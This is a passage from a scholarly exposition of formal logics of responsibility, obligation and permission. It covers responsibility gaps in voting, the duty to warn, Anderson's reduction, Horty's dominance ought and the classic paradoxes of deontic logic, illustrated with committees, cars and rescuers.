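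In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to three colleagues, who settle it by majority vote on paper ballots. If the director of the chemical plant has the same choice, she is a dictator at the start, and the gap disappears. Kim, Lee and Max are no more responsible than before, but the director is responsible for the injury even if she leaves the decision to them and they vote for the valve. That seems right for a manager who delegates to avoid an unpopular decision, but harsh for one who had good reason to trust the committee.

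The theorem covers gaps at both results, but an investigation of harm usually needs to consider only the harmful one. In the game with the car and the pedestrian, each could have prevented the collision, so there is no gap for harm. Neither is a dictator, because neither could have guaranteed a collision. The game still has a gap on Naumov and Tao's definition, since nobody is responsible when there is no collision. The theorem also requires exactly two possible results. With a third, an agent might be able to prevent any particular result without being able to guarantee one, and then there is no gap and no dictator.

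If agents do not know all the earlier moves, an agent is responsible only if it knew which strategy would have worked. Naumov and Tao distinguish an *epistemic* dictator, who knows how to secure either result, from a *semi-epistemic* one, who knows how to secure one result and has a strategy for the other but may not know what it is. Having an epistemic dictator on every path is sufficient but not necessary to rule out a responsibility gap, while having at least a semi-epistemic dictator on every path is necessary but not sufficient.

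Drawing straws, which settled a tied election for a seat on Northumberland County Council in 2017, shows why a semi-epistemic dictator is not enough to ensure that someone is responsible for the outcome. Suppose Alice holds two straws, and Bob wins the seat if he picks the right one. He can also withdraw and let Alice have the seat. So Bob knows how to lose, but he doesn't know which straw would make him win. If he picks the wrong one, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

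### Voting in order

The committee members could also vote openly, one after another. Suppose Kim votes first, then Lee, then Max. Kim still cannot guarantee safety. Lee can if Kim has voted no, and Max can unless both of the others have voted yes.

| Votes (Kim, Lee, Max) | Responsible in a secret ballot | Responsible in an open vote |
|---|---|---|
| **yes, yes, yes** | nobody | nobody |
| **yes, yes, no** | nobody | nobody |
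| **yes, no, yes** | nobody | Max |
| **no, yes, yes** | nobody | Lee and Max |

Voting in order halves the gap, but it also creates a case of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which two people are responsible for the same injury. Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion as undesirable because it encourages people to leave prevention to others and to blame each other afterwards. For an investigator, though, a gap is usually worse, because with diffusion there is at least somebody to question, even if Lee and Max may argue about which of them should have voted no.

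The effect of fixing the order in which agents act depends on the game. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. If they choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, each man can match her, so both are responsible if the team is disqualified. If the men choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible. Having the men choose first therefore removes the gap without adding diffusion. No order does this for the committee, because its members have identical powers and changing the order only changes which member acts at each point. In the clemency case, where a prisoner's petition needs the support of both the board and the governor, a gap remains whichever of them acts first.

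Acting in order never takes away a strategy that guaranteed prevention, so it cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once. Jiang and Naumov cite give-way signs and the rule of priority to the right as orders that work on the road. These determine which driver must react to the other, and therefore who is responsible for a crash.

Naumov and Tao's *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) studies diffusion in procedures where agents take turns and see every earlier move. If both good and bad results count, any such procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and with two agents one of them must be a dictator from the start. The converse fails, because a dictatorship can still have diffusion. The United States Congress is a dictator in the theorem's sense, since it can kill a bill outright, or pass it and override a veto. Yet if the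 President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both could have made the bill law and both are responsible for its failure. Naumov and Tao mention majority voting by paper ballot as a way to avoid both diffusion and dictatorship. In the case of Kim, Lee and Max, it avoids diffusion only because nobody is responsible for anything.

### Responsibility for a gap

If Kim and Lee both vote yes in an open vote, nobody is responsible for the injury. But either of them could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for any injury that occurred. If Kim had voted no, an injury could have happened only if Lee and Max both voted yes, and both would then have been responsible. If Lee had voted no after Kim's yes, Max would have been responsible for any injury. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls this second-order responsibility, which an agent has for a harm if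 the outcome is in the gap, where the harm occurs and nobody is responsible for it, and the agent had an action that guaranteed an outcome outside it.

After the votes yes, yes, no, Kim and Lee therefore have second-order responsibility, and Max does not. Coalition blame failed to produce this result. Jiang and Naumov recommend higher-order responsibility over group responsibility, arguing that it avoids diffusion of responsibility. It does so in their example of three factories polluting a river, but not in the committee, where Kim and Lee share second-order responsibility.

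If nobody has even second-order responsibility for some outcomes, we can ask who could have avoided those, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, this process closes the gap by order *n* at the latest, provided that the harm was avoidable. The proof works backwards from a combination of actions that avoids harm if everybody follows it. If the last agent departs from it after the others have followed it, that agent could have guaranteed safety and has first-order responsibility. If an earlier agent departs from it, that agent could have kept to it, and then either no harm would have occurred or somebody would have been responsible at a lower order. So if nobody is responsible at a lower order, this agent is responsible at the next one. For the committee, order two is enough.

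The method does not help with the secret ballot, where every injury lies in the gap. Avoiding the gap there means avoiding the injury, which nobody could guarantee. The order of responsibility also does not measure how serious somebody's conduct was. In one version of the river example, three factories act in turn, each with enough pollutant to kill all the fish. If the first factory dumps its pollutant, the fish die whatever the others do. Yet it has only third-order responsibility, because the other two could still have polluted the river if it had refrained. Most people would blame it for killing the fish, not for failing to leave somebody else accountable.

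Checking for gaps becomes hard as the number of agents grows. A table for *n* voters with two options each has 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries, so Jiang and Naumov describe a procedure by a logical formula for its safe outcomes, which can be much shorter. First-order responsibility leaves no gap if *for every* harmful combination of actions *there is* an agent with an action such that, *for all* later actions, no harm follows. This condition has three alternating quantifiers and begins with "for every", which puts the problem of checking it in the complexity class Π<sub>3</sub>. Each further order of responsibility adds two more quantifiers. Deciding whether responsibility up to order *d* closes the gap is Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem with 2*d* + 1 alternating quantifiers that begin with "for every". No known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable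 time.

Testing for diffusion is Π<sub>2</sub>-complete and needs one fewer alternation than testing for a first-order gap. Jiang and Naumov prove in their paper on gaps and diffusion that testing whether both are absent is also Π<sub>2</sub>-complete, although they had expected it to be at least as hard as testing for a gap.

### Knowing how somebody else could have prevented it

So far the committee has known that the valve was defective. Suppose instead that either the new valve or the old one is defective, and only the plant's engineer, who has no vote, knows which. No combination of votes is safe in both cases, so if the test for blame requires knowing how to prevent the injury, even the three voters together are not blamable. The engineer could not have prevented the injury alone, but she knew how any two of the voters could have prevented it.

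*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) introduces an operator for this situation. The formula B<sub>C</sub><sup>D</sup>φ means that φ is true and coalition C knew how coalition D could have prevented it. More exactly, D had a joint action such that φ is false on every play where D takes that action from a state C could not distinguish from the actual one. If C and D are the same coalition, this is the ordinary test with knowledge. The formula also covers the passenger who heard a truck's speed on the radio and said nothing to the driver.

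Naumov and Tao base the operator on a killing in California. On October 27, 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff, an undergraduate who had lost romantic interest in him. Less than two months earlier, he had told Lawrence Moore, a psychiatrist at the university's clinic, that he intended to buy a gun and murder her. Moore informed the campus police. Tarasoff's parents later sued the university.

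In the model, Poddar's depression peaks in October or November, and he may attack Tarasoff then. Her parents can take her away in one of the two months. She dies if he attacks while she is at home.

| | Parents take her away in October | Parents take her away in November |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack in October** | no harm | death |
| **Attack in November** | death | no harm |

The university knows that the dangerous month is October, but the parents don't. Neither month the parents could choose is safe in both states, so they are not blamable. Poddar is blamable because refraining from the attack is safe in either month. B<sub>university</sub><sup>parents</sup>(death) is true because the university knows that a holiday in October would save her.

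In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone "incurs an obligation to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". The therapist can meet this obligation by, for example, warning the victim or notifying the police. The duty also covers dangers that the therapist should have recognised by the standards of the profession, so it is wider than the operator, which requires C to have actually known what D could do.

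In another respect, the operator is too broad to establish a breach of duty. If the university had warned the parents and they had ignored the warning, the university would still have known how they could prevent the death, so the formula would still be true. We can exclude this case by adding that D did not know how to prevent the harm, which gives B<sub>C</sub><sup>D</sup>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>D</sub>φ. An investigator must still establish that C could have reached D in time, which requires a model that includes giving the warning as one of C's actions.

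Like B, the operator extends to larger groups, such as the engineer together with the plant's gardener, who knew nothing. Naumov and Tao list four ways to restrict it to minimal groups. One counts only the smallest groups that knew how D could have prevented the harm, and another counts only the smallest groups that knew how anybody could have prevented it. The operator can express all four, so they leave the choice to whoever applies it.

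## Deriving obligations and permissions from avoidability

A finding that someone could have prevented a harm does not yet imply that they ought to have done so. Alan Ross Anderson, an American logician, connected obligation with avoidability in 1956, and the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger independently developed nearly the same idea at about that time. Anderson added a single constant to the logic of necessity. This is V, a proposition saying that someone has broken a norm or that the bad thing has happened. He then defined obligation as follows:

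OA = □(¬A → V)

A is obligatory if V is true in every possible world where A is false. It follows that A is forbidden if A necessarily implies V, □(A → V), and permitted if A is true and V is false in some possible world, ◊(A ∧ ¬V).

### The axiom of avoidance

The definition alone allows the same thing to be both obligatory and forbidden. If V is true in every possible world, then □(¬A → V) is true whatever A is. Anderson excluded this with the axiom ¬□V, which means that at least one possible world contains no violation. From it we can derive that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, which is axiom D of SDL and which Anderson called the axiom of avoidance:

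1. Suppose that OA and O¬A are both true.
2. By the definition, □(¬A → V) and □(A → V).
3. In every possible world A is either true or false, and V follows in both cases. So □V.
4. This contradicts ¬□V, so OA and O¬A cannot both be true. Hence OA → ¬O¬A, which is OA → PA.

The converse also holds. If □V were true, A and ¬A would both be obligatory, so anyone who accepts the axiom of avoidance must accept ¬□V.

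A similar argument shows that whatever is obligatory is possible. If A were obligatory but impossible, ¬A would be true in every possible world, and so would V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result, OA → ◊A, "Kant's Law", and notes that the reduced system contains every theorem of SDL.

Anderson's axiom, ¬□V, makes violation avoidable only in a weak sense, because it doesn't refer to any agent. Ana and Ben, the drivers who meet head-on and must each swerve north or south, miss each other in two of the four possible combinations. If V is the collision, the axiom is true, but neither driver has an action that guarantees a miss.

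### When only one course of events is possible

The reduction breaks down if determinism is true and the actual course of events is the only possible one. A proposition is then necessary exactly when it is true, so we can drop the □ from each formula:

1. ¬□V becomes ¬V, so no violation occurs.
2. OA becomes ¬A → V. Since V is false, this is true if A is true and false if A is false.
3. Hence OA ↔ A.

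If determinism is true, the reduction makes whatever happens obligatory and whatever does not happen forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these implications catastrophic. Ernst Mally's 1926 system, the first formal system of deontic logic, had the same theorem for a different reason.

An investigator can produce this collapse without believing in determinism. Suppose their model of a crash includes only the course of events in the car's log. If the log contains a violation, the model contradicts ¬□V. If it doesn't, everything the car did is obligatory in the model. We can derive informative duties only if the model also includes things the car could have done but didn't.

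### The meaning of V

Writers on Anderson's system have interpreted ¬V, "the good thing", as what morality requires, as the law, and as the absence of all hell breaking loose. Lokhorst (2006) complains in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* that most such interpretations sound like poetry. He proves that in most Andersonian systems that can express "for every proposition *p*", ¬V is equivalent to the claim that all obligations are fulfilled. If ¬V is true, then so is everything it implies, which by definition is everything obligatory. Conversely, ¬V implies itself and is therefore obligatory, so if all obligations are fulfilled, ¬V is true.

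The reduction therefore cannot explain what makes something obligatory, since V already means that some obligation is unfulfilled. We can avoid this circularity by replacing V with a specific harm, such as the collision *h*. Avoiding *h* is then trivially obligatory, and so is anything whose absence guarantees *h*. But in the game with the car and the pedestrian, this implies only that the car must brake or the pedestrian must wait, as in SDL.

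In Anderson's original definition, every necessary truth is obligatory, because if A cannot be false, □(¬A → V) is vacuously true. In 1967 he also changed the conditional to relevant implication, under which the first part must have some bearing on the second. The new definition is OA = ¬A → V, with no □.

This version has its own odd consequence, that whatever is the case ought to be permitted. Suppose A is true. If ¬V is also true, then ¬V does not imply ¬A, so A is permitted. Given A, then, ¬V implies that A is permitted, which by the definition makes it obligatory that A is permitted. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson’s Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, points out that wherever slavery exists, forbidding it would be forbidden. He blames the axiom (A → B) → (OA → OB) and recommends a weaker rule that applies only when A → B is a theorem.

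### A logic of safety

Anderson also tried to define safety. In 1968 he introduced a constant G for "the good thing" and an operator Rw, "it is without risk that":

RwA = A → G

So A is safe if A guarantees the good thing. Anderson's example is chess, where White has twenty possible opening moves. He thought each was safe in this sense, because making it guarantees that White has not broken the rules.

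Lokhorst objects that if A guarantees the good thing, so does A together with anything else, since RwA → Rw(A ∧ B) is a theorem. So if it is safe for John to drink a glass of water, it is also safe for him to drink it and detonate a bomb. The chess example fails for the same reason. A player could move a knight and also put spare kings on the board, so moving the knight does not guarantee that the rules are kept.

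Lokhorst proposes that A is safe if it does *not* guarantee the *bad* thing:

SA = ¬(A → V)

Under Lokhorst's definition, drinking water is safe, but drinking water while detonating a bomb is not. He declines to conclude that his definition is better in general. He notes that the Oxford English Dictionary lists eleven senses of "safety", and that causes, knowledge, probability and time all seem to matter. He thinks it unrealistic to expect propositional logic with one extra constant to capture all this.

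His caution is justified, because the new definition counts far too much dangerous conduct as safe. If V is the collision, a car that continues towards the pedestrian is "safe" because she might wait. So is a blindfolded driver who might get home without hitting anyone. SA is the same formula as Anderson's PA, so Lokhorst has in effect defined "safe" as "permitted".

Anderson's definition suits a game better, because an action in a game is a complete choice. If detonating the bomb is an option, we list "drink" and "drink and detonate" as separate actions, and only the first guarantees the good thing. Similarly, braking guarantees no collision, but continuing does not.

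### Ten senses of "ought implies can"

Kant's Law is one version of the principle that ought implies can. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) collects ten versions from the philosophical literature and formalises them in STIT logic. O<sub>a</sub>φ means that φ ought to be the case for agent *a*, and [*a*]φ means that what *a* does guarantees φ. □φ means that φ is settled, and ◊φ means that φ can still come about. Unlike the operator S, [*a*]φ can be true even if φ was settled in advance.

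| Sense of "can" | Ought implies | If O<sub>a</sub>φ, then | Excludes duties about the inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possibility** | 1. Logical possibility | ¬O<sub>a</sub>¬φ | no |
| | 2. Actual possibility | ◊φ | no |
| **Ability** | 3. Ability | ◊[*a*]φ | no |
| **Violability** | 4. Violability | ◊¬φ | yes |
| | 5. Refrainability | ◊[*a*]¬[*a*]φ | yes |
| **Control** | 6. Opportunity | ◊φ ∧ ◊¬φ | yes |
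| | 7. Ability and opportunity | ◊[*a*]φ ∧ ◊φ ∧ ◊¬φ | yes |
| | 8. Control | ◊[*a*]φ ∧ ◊[*a*]¬φ | yes |
| **Normative** | 9. Normatively can | O<sub>a</sub>◊φ | no |
| | 10. Normatively able | O<sub>a</sub>◊[*a*]φ | no |

The first reading is the axiom of avoidance, now relative to an agent. Even this has critics, such as the logician E. J. Lemmon, who thought moral dilemmas were counterexamples. The second reading is Kant's Law, under which, for example, someone tied to a chair has no duty to open the window, even though opening it is logically possible. If φ is the absence of a harm, the third reading implies that an agent has a duty to avoid the harm only if the harm is avoidable for that agent, at least in games with one move.

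The fourth and fifth readings concern breaking a duty. Van Berkel and Lyon present refrainability as the stronger of the two, because it requires the agent itself to be able to refrain, whereas violability allows something else to break the duty, such as a gust of wind closing the window. But the two formulas are equivalent in their models, which cover a single moment, because if φ can fail, it fails on some play, and what the agent does on that play does not guarantee φ. Both readings are also too weak on their own. A duty to bring about a lunar eclipse satisfies them, since anyone can break it.

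The readings in the control group therefore require that both failure and success be possible. The normative readings require only that fulfilling a duty *ought* to be possible, so a debtor who cannot pay may still have a duty to pay.

We can test the main readings on some earlier cases:

| Duty | Possible (2) | Able (3) | Violable (4) | Control (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The car must avoid a collision, and can brake** | yes | yes | yes | no |
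| **The car must avoid a collision, but cannot stop in time** | no | no | yes | no |
| **Ana must avoid Ben** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **The grandfather must hide his gun** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Anyone must see to it that 1 + 1 = 2** | yes | yes | no | no |

The first row is a strong argument against requiring full control. A car that can brake cannot guarantee a collision, because the pedestrian may wait, so the eighth reading would release the car from any duty to avoid a collision. Van Berkel and Lyon suggest that this reading may be too strong, but they do not recommend any of the ten. The seventh reading fits duties to avoid harm best. It requires that the agent can guarantee safety and that safety is not already certain.

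Accepting one reading can commit us to others. Ability commits us to actual possibility, because whatever a choice can guarantee is possible. Actual possibility in turn commits us to logical possibility, because if φ and ¬φ were both obligatory, the impossible φ ∧ ¬φ would be obligatory too. Normative ability, the tenth reading, is independent of the first three. The ninth reading holds even in van Berkel and Lyon's weakest logic, because every duty is fulfilled in an ideal world and is therefore possible there. But the agent may be unable to guarantee that a duty is fulfilled there, even if all the agent's duties are consistent, and then the tenth reading fails.

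Van Berkel and Lyon handle readings 4 to 8 partly by redefinition. In their basic logic, tautologies are obligatory, as in SDL. To exclude duties about the inevitable, they define a "deliberative" obligation as an ordinary obligation whose content can also fail to hold. For the control reading, the agent must be able to guarantee that failure. Violability is then true by definition, and a logic that includes the ability reading automatically includes readings 6, 7 and 8 for deliberative obligations. They concede that this solution may look ad hoc. The vacuous obligations remain in the logic, but the definition lets us leave them out of a list of duties.

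### Horty's dominance ought

An agent's ability to avoid a harm is not enough to create a duty to avoid it, since people can do many things they have no duty to do. Deriving the duty also requires a way to rank actions. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) summarises Horty's theory, which uses a ranking of outcomes to compare actions. One action dominates another if its result is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. In a game with finitely many actions, the agent ought to see to φ if every optimal action guarantees φ.

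Suppose we score each cell of the game with the car and the pedestrian 1 if there is no harm and 0 if there is:

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Car brakes** | 1 | 1 |
| **Car continues** | 1 | 0 |

Braking is as good as continuing if the pedestrian waits, and better if she crosses. Braking therefore dominates continuing and is the only optimal action, so the car ought to brake. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian ought to wait. Both duties were missing from SDL and from Anderson's reduction.

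According to van Berkel and Lyon, we can obtain the same logic from ideal worlds instead of scores by adding conditions on which worlds can be ideal for an agent. The most important condition is that if one result of a choice is ideal, all of its results are. The cell where the car continues and the pedestrian waits then cannot be ideal for the car, because continuing can also lead to harm. This leaves only the top row, where the car brakes. In SDL, we counted all three safe cells as ideal, so it did not follow that the car should brake.

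When the scores depend only on whether the harm occurs, an agent has a duty to ensure safety exactly when the harm is avoidable for it. An action that guarantees safety scores 1 whatever the other agents do, while any other action scores 0 in at least one case. So if the harm is avoidable, the safe actions dominate all the others. If it isn't, no optimal action guarantees safety, so the agent has no such duty.

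An agent can still have a duty to do what might help. In the clemency case, if the board and the governor decide simultaneously, the governor cannot guarantee the prisoner's survival. But supporting the petition saves the prisoner if the board also supports it, and is never worse than refusing. Supporting therefore dominates refusing, so the governor ought to support the petition.

The three committee members who vote in secret on a defective valve are in a similar position. Voting no prevents the injury if the other two are split, and makes no difference otherwise, so each ought to vote no. If Kim and Lee vote yes and Max votes no, Kim and Lee have each broken a duty and Max has not. Criticising Kim and Lee on this basis is more natural than criticising them for second-order responsibility, because the criticism depends on how they voted.

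The method can fail if the scores include anything besides harm. Suppose braking delays the car slightly, so that both cells in the top row score 0.99. Continuing is now slightly better if the pedestrian waits and much worse if she crosses, so neither action dominates the other and there is no duty to brake. This is true even if she is almost certain to cross, because dominance doesn't depend on probabilities or on the size of the difference. For the same reason, Horty's theory implies no obligation to gamble $5 for a chance of $10, and none to keep the money. To derive a firm duty to avoid harm, we have to rank actions by harm first and use delay only to choose between actions that are equally safe.

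### Permission to ensure and permission to admit

Once we know which actions an agent is permitted to take, we can ask what outcomes they allow. Shi distinguishes between actions that *ensure* an outcome, whatever the other agents do, and actions that *admit* it, or leave it possible. An action ensures φ exactly when it does not admit ¬φ. If there is only one agent and nothing is left to chance, ensuring and admitting are the same.

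In Shi's example, a city plans a large factory on a river. A smaller factory upstream can already dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and more than 100 grams in total will kill the fish. If the large factory dumps 40 grams or less, it ensures that the fish survive. If it dumps between 40 and 100 grams, it only admits their survival. The city then permits the factory to dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed".

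The factory could interpret this as a limit of 40 grams or of 100. Under the higher limit, it could dump 100 grams while the other factory dumps 60, and the fish would die although the large factory had stayed within its limit. The lower limit rules this out. Shi calls permissions of this form *strong*, because they permit every action of a certain kind. A *weak* permission requires only that at least one permitted action is of that kind. There are therefore four permissions for agent *a*:

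- **Weak permission to admit**, WA<sub>a</sub>φ: some permitted action admits φ.
- **Weak permission to ensure**, WE<sub>a</sub>φ: some permitted action ensures φ.
- **Strong permission to ensure**, SE<sub>a</sub>φ: every action that ensures φ is permitted.
- **Strong permission to admit**, SA<sub>a</sub>φ: every action that admits φ is permitted.

Shi illustrates the weak permissions with a contract that obliges the factory to dump a minimum amount. If the minimum is 30 grams, the factory is permitted to dump 35, which ensures that the fish survive. If the minimum is 50, no permitted amount ensures their survival, but some permitted amounts admit it.

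Strong permission to ensure, SE<sub>a</sub>φ, requires only that all the safe amounts are permitted, so it remains true if the factory may also dump 90 grams. The lower limit follows only if we also assume that the regulation permits nothing else. To state a duty to protect the fish, we have to deny that any permitted action admits their death, ¬WA<sub>a</sub>(the fish die). If the permitted actions are the optimal ones in Horty's sense, this denial is his condition for what an agent ought to see to.

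Like Anderson's RwA, the two strong permissions require everything of a certain kind to be acceptable. If every action that admits φ is permitted, so is every action that admits φ together with something else. Shi proves that none of the four permissions can be defined in terms of the other three, so a language for norms needs all four. He also gives a complete set of axioms and shows that the time to check a formula grows in proportion to the size of the formula times the size of the model.

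Weak permission to ensure is a useful check on a set of rules because it shows whether they leave the agent a permitted way to prevent a harm. Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and was hit by the lorry behind him, could have prevented the collision by driving on. If the law forbade that, the only action that ensured safety was illegal, so WE<sub>uncle</sub>(no collision) was false. B would still be true of him, but the falsity of WE explains better than B does why most people would not blame him.

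Shi's permissions apply to one action at a time, so his model cannot yet express rules in which one action affects whether a later one is permitted. He gives the example of a child who is allowed one ice cream a day and so may not have one in the afternoon after eating one in the morning. Limits on a driver's hours at the wheel are rules of the same kind.

### Abilities that depend on norms

In all these definitions, an agent that ensures an outcome does so even if everyone else breaks the rules. By this standard, a driver on an ordinary two-way road cannot ensure safety, because any oncoming car might suddenly cross the centre line. *Information walls and norm-dependent abilities* (Naumov and Zhang, 2026) defines a weaker ability, which an agent has if it can ensure the outcome provided that the others follow the norms.

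In their example, Ben, Charles and David each bring one dish to a party. Ben can cook bruschetta, beef or blueberry pie. Charles can cook cranberry pie, chicken or coconut pie, and David can cook date pie, duck or daikon salad. Charles and David are vegetarians and Ben is not. The social norm is not to bring a dish that none of the others can eat, so Ben may not bring beef, but Charles may bring chicken and David may bring duck.

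The three do not know each other's diets. Charles therefore doesn't know that he is allowed to bring chicken, and if he only does what he *knows* to be allowed, he will bring one of his two pies. David can bring a date pie, which he knows is allowed, and thereby guarantee at least two pies at the party. If Charles were willing to risk breaking the norm, David could guarantee only one. (A displayed formula in the paper mistakenly lists chicken and duck among the dishes that Charles and David know to be allowed. The surrounding text and the definition both exclude them.)

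An agent has a **norm-dependent ability** to achieve φ if it has an action that meets two conditions:

1. The agent knows, before talking to anyone, that the action is allowed.
2. The action guarantees φ in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, as long as each of the others takes an action that they know, or could learn from those they can talk to, is allowed.

The second condition makes the ability depend on who can communicate. Naumov and Zhang divide the agents into groups separated by "information walls" and let them share knowledge only within their own group. If Ben and Charles can talk, Charles may learn that Ben eats meat and bring chicken after all, so David can guarantee only one pie. An extra wall can therefore increase an agent's ability, whereas on most other definitions more communication never reduces what agents can do. An agent also never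 gains by revealing what it knows, because this can only add to the actions the others know are allowed. Naumov and Zhang compare this with lawyers' advice to remain silent.

The logic's completeness proof uses a technique from cryptography. It gives each agent a private number, so that two agents who otherwise know the same things can still learn something from each other. One of the logic's axioms is that an agent with a norm-dependent ability knows it has that ability.

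Norms can make a harm avoidable in this conditional sense when it was not avoidable before. Suppose Ana and Ben both know a rule that drivers who meet head-on must swerve to their own right. If Ana is travelling east and Ben west, she must swerve south and he must swerve north, and they miss each other. Each can now guarantee a miss as long as the other obeys the rule. If Ana swerves south as required, but Ben also swerves south and hits her, Ben is the one open to criticism because he broke the rule.

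The same assumption can justify dangerous driving. If pedestrians are forbidden to cross at a certain point, a car that continues at full speed counts as guaranteeing safety when they are assumed to obey. But a young child may not know the rule or remember it. Anyone who claims that a harm was avoidable therefore has to specify whose compliance they are assuming, and for a car near a school, the children's compliance should not be assumed.

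## Wrong inferences in standard deontic logic

A set of norms usually implies further norms that nobody wrote down. In SDL some of these are absurd, and logicians have collected the worst of them since the 1940s as the paradoxes of deontic logic. Each paradox can serve as a test for software that reasons about harm: an engineer enters the premises and checks whether the absurd conclusion follows. (Chisholm's and Forrester's paradoxes, which concern duties that apply only after a violation, need separate treatment.)

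### Consequences of an obligation

Several paradoxes depend on a consequence of necessitation and K that logicians call RM: whatever follows logically from an obligatory proposition is also obligatory. Let K<sub>g</sub>*r* mean "the guard knows that a robbery is under way". RM then gives these results:

| Paradox | Obligation | Derived obligation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ross** | Jones mails the letter: O*m* | Jones mails the letter or burns it: O(*m* ∨ *b*) |
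| **Good Samaritan** | Jones helps Smith, and Smith is the victim of a robbery: O(*h* ∧ *r*) | Smith is the victim of a robbery: O*r* |
| **Åqvist** | The guard knows that a robbery is under way: OK<sub>g</sub>*r* | A robbery is under way: O*r* |

RM applies in every row because *m* implies *m* ∨ *b*, *h* ∧ *r* implies *r*, and knowing that a robbery is under way implies that one is.

In the paradox that the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941, Jones ought to mail a letter, and SDL derives that he ought to mail it or burn it. Burning the letter fulfils the derived obligation but makes mailing it impossible. A defender of SDL can reply that Jones still has the original obligation, and that fulfilling it also fulfils everything derived from it. This reply works as long as he can still mail the letter. But suppose a car ought to brake, and its software derives that it ought to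 brake or swerve onto the pavement. If the brakes fail, swerving is the only way left to fulfil the derived obligation, so a planner that maximises the number of fulfilled obligations will swerve.

The Good Samaritan paradox, which Arthur Prior described in 1958, has a worse result. If an ambulance service ought to treat the people injured in a crash, it follows that there ought to be injured people. If the system also has a rule requiring that nobody be injured, it is inconsistent, because axiom D excludes conflicting obligations. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the system can derive that any harm is obligatory.

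Rewriting the duty as a conditional, *r* → O*h* (if Smith is the victim of a robbery, Jones ought to help him), solves the problem when *h* is a general kind of help, such as lending Smith money, but not when *h* is "Jones treats the wounds Smith received in the robbery", because *h* then implies *r*. Given that the robbery happened, O*h* follows, and RM again yields O*r*.

Another remedy is to count something as a duty only if it can still fail to happen, as van Berkel and Lyon do when they define deliberative obligation. Once the robbery is over, it cannot be undone, so it cannot be the content of a duty. But the restriction does not help with future harm. Suppose a hospital ought to treat the casualties of tomorrow's storm. There may yet be no casualties, so the restriction does not block the conclusion that there ought to be some.

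Lennart Åqvist's 1967 paradox affects any system with a duty to detect danger. In standard deontic logic, if a gas monitor ought to detect a leak that has occurred, then there ought to be a leak. Making the duty conditional does not help. The conditional version, *r* → OK<sub>g</sub>*r*, says that if there is a leak (*r*), the monitor (*g*) ought to know about it. When there is a leak, this implies OK<sub>g</sub>*r*, from which O*r* follows as before.

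We might say instead that the guard ought to know *whether* a robbery is under way, O(K<sub>g</sub>*r* ∨ K<sub>g</sub>¬*r*). This does not imply that there ought to be a robbery. But there ought not to be one, so no ideal world contains a robbery, and in every ideal world the guard knows that there is none. SDL therefore implies OK<sub>g</sub>¬*r*, which means that the guard ought to know that there is no robbery, even while one is under way.

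### Obligations that nobody can break

Necessitation makes every theorem obligatory, so it is obligatory that a patient either dies or does not die. Nobody can break this obligation, but it clutters a list of duties and prevents SDL from describing a situation with no obligations.

The necessitation rule produces wrong obligations when a programmer enters facts as axioms. Suppose the axioms of a crash model include the car's speed, its distance from a pedestrian and the physics of braking, and together imply that the car hits her. "The car hits the pedestrian" is then a theorem, so necessitation makes this unavoidable collision obligatory. Entering such facts as premises avoids the problem, because necessitation does not apply to premises.

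### Permission to choose

"You may sleep on the sofa-bed or in the guest room" normally means that you may choose either. In SDL, P(*s* ∨ *g*) is true as long as at least one of the two is permissible, so it does not imply P*s* ∧ P*g*. Suppose a hospital's rules permit drug A for a patient but forbid drug B, to which she is allergic. "The nurse may give A or B" is then true in SDL, and a nurse who reads it in the ordinary way might give B.

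Adding the missing inference as an axiom makes things worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows:

1. P*p* → P(*p* ∨ *q*). By RM, if *p* ∨ *q* were forbidden, *p* would be forbidden too.
2. P(*p* ∨ *q*) → (P*p* ∧ P*q*). This is the new axiom.
3. P*p* → P*q*, from 1 and 2.

So if anything is permissible, everything is. Nothing can be obligatory either, because if O*p* were true, D would give P*p*, and line 3 would then give P¬*p*, which means that *p* is not obligatory. Under the axiom, a car that may turn left may also run over a pedestrian. But if the axiom is dropped, permission to pass an obstacle on the left or the right no longer implies permission to pass on the left.

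### Ten miners and two shafts

Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the shaft that the miners are in, all ten survive, but if they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the miner who is lowest down dies. These are the numbers of survivors, with an average for the case in which A and B are equally likely:

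| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block A** | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Block B** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Block neither** | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Let *a* and *b* mean that the miners are in A and in B, and let *x* and *y* mean that the rescuers block A and block B. Reasoning by cases leads to a contradiction:

1. *a* ∨ *b*. The miners are in one shaft or the other.
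2. *a* → O*x*. If they are in A, the rescuers ought to block A.
3. *b* → O*y*. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B.
4. O*x* ∨ O*y*, from 1 to 3.
5. O(¬*x* ∧ ¬*y*). The rescuers ought to block neither.
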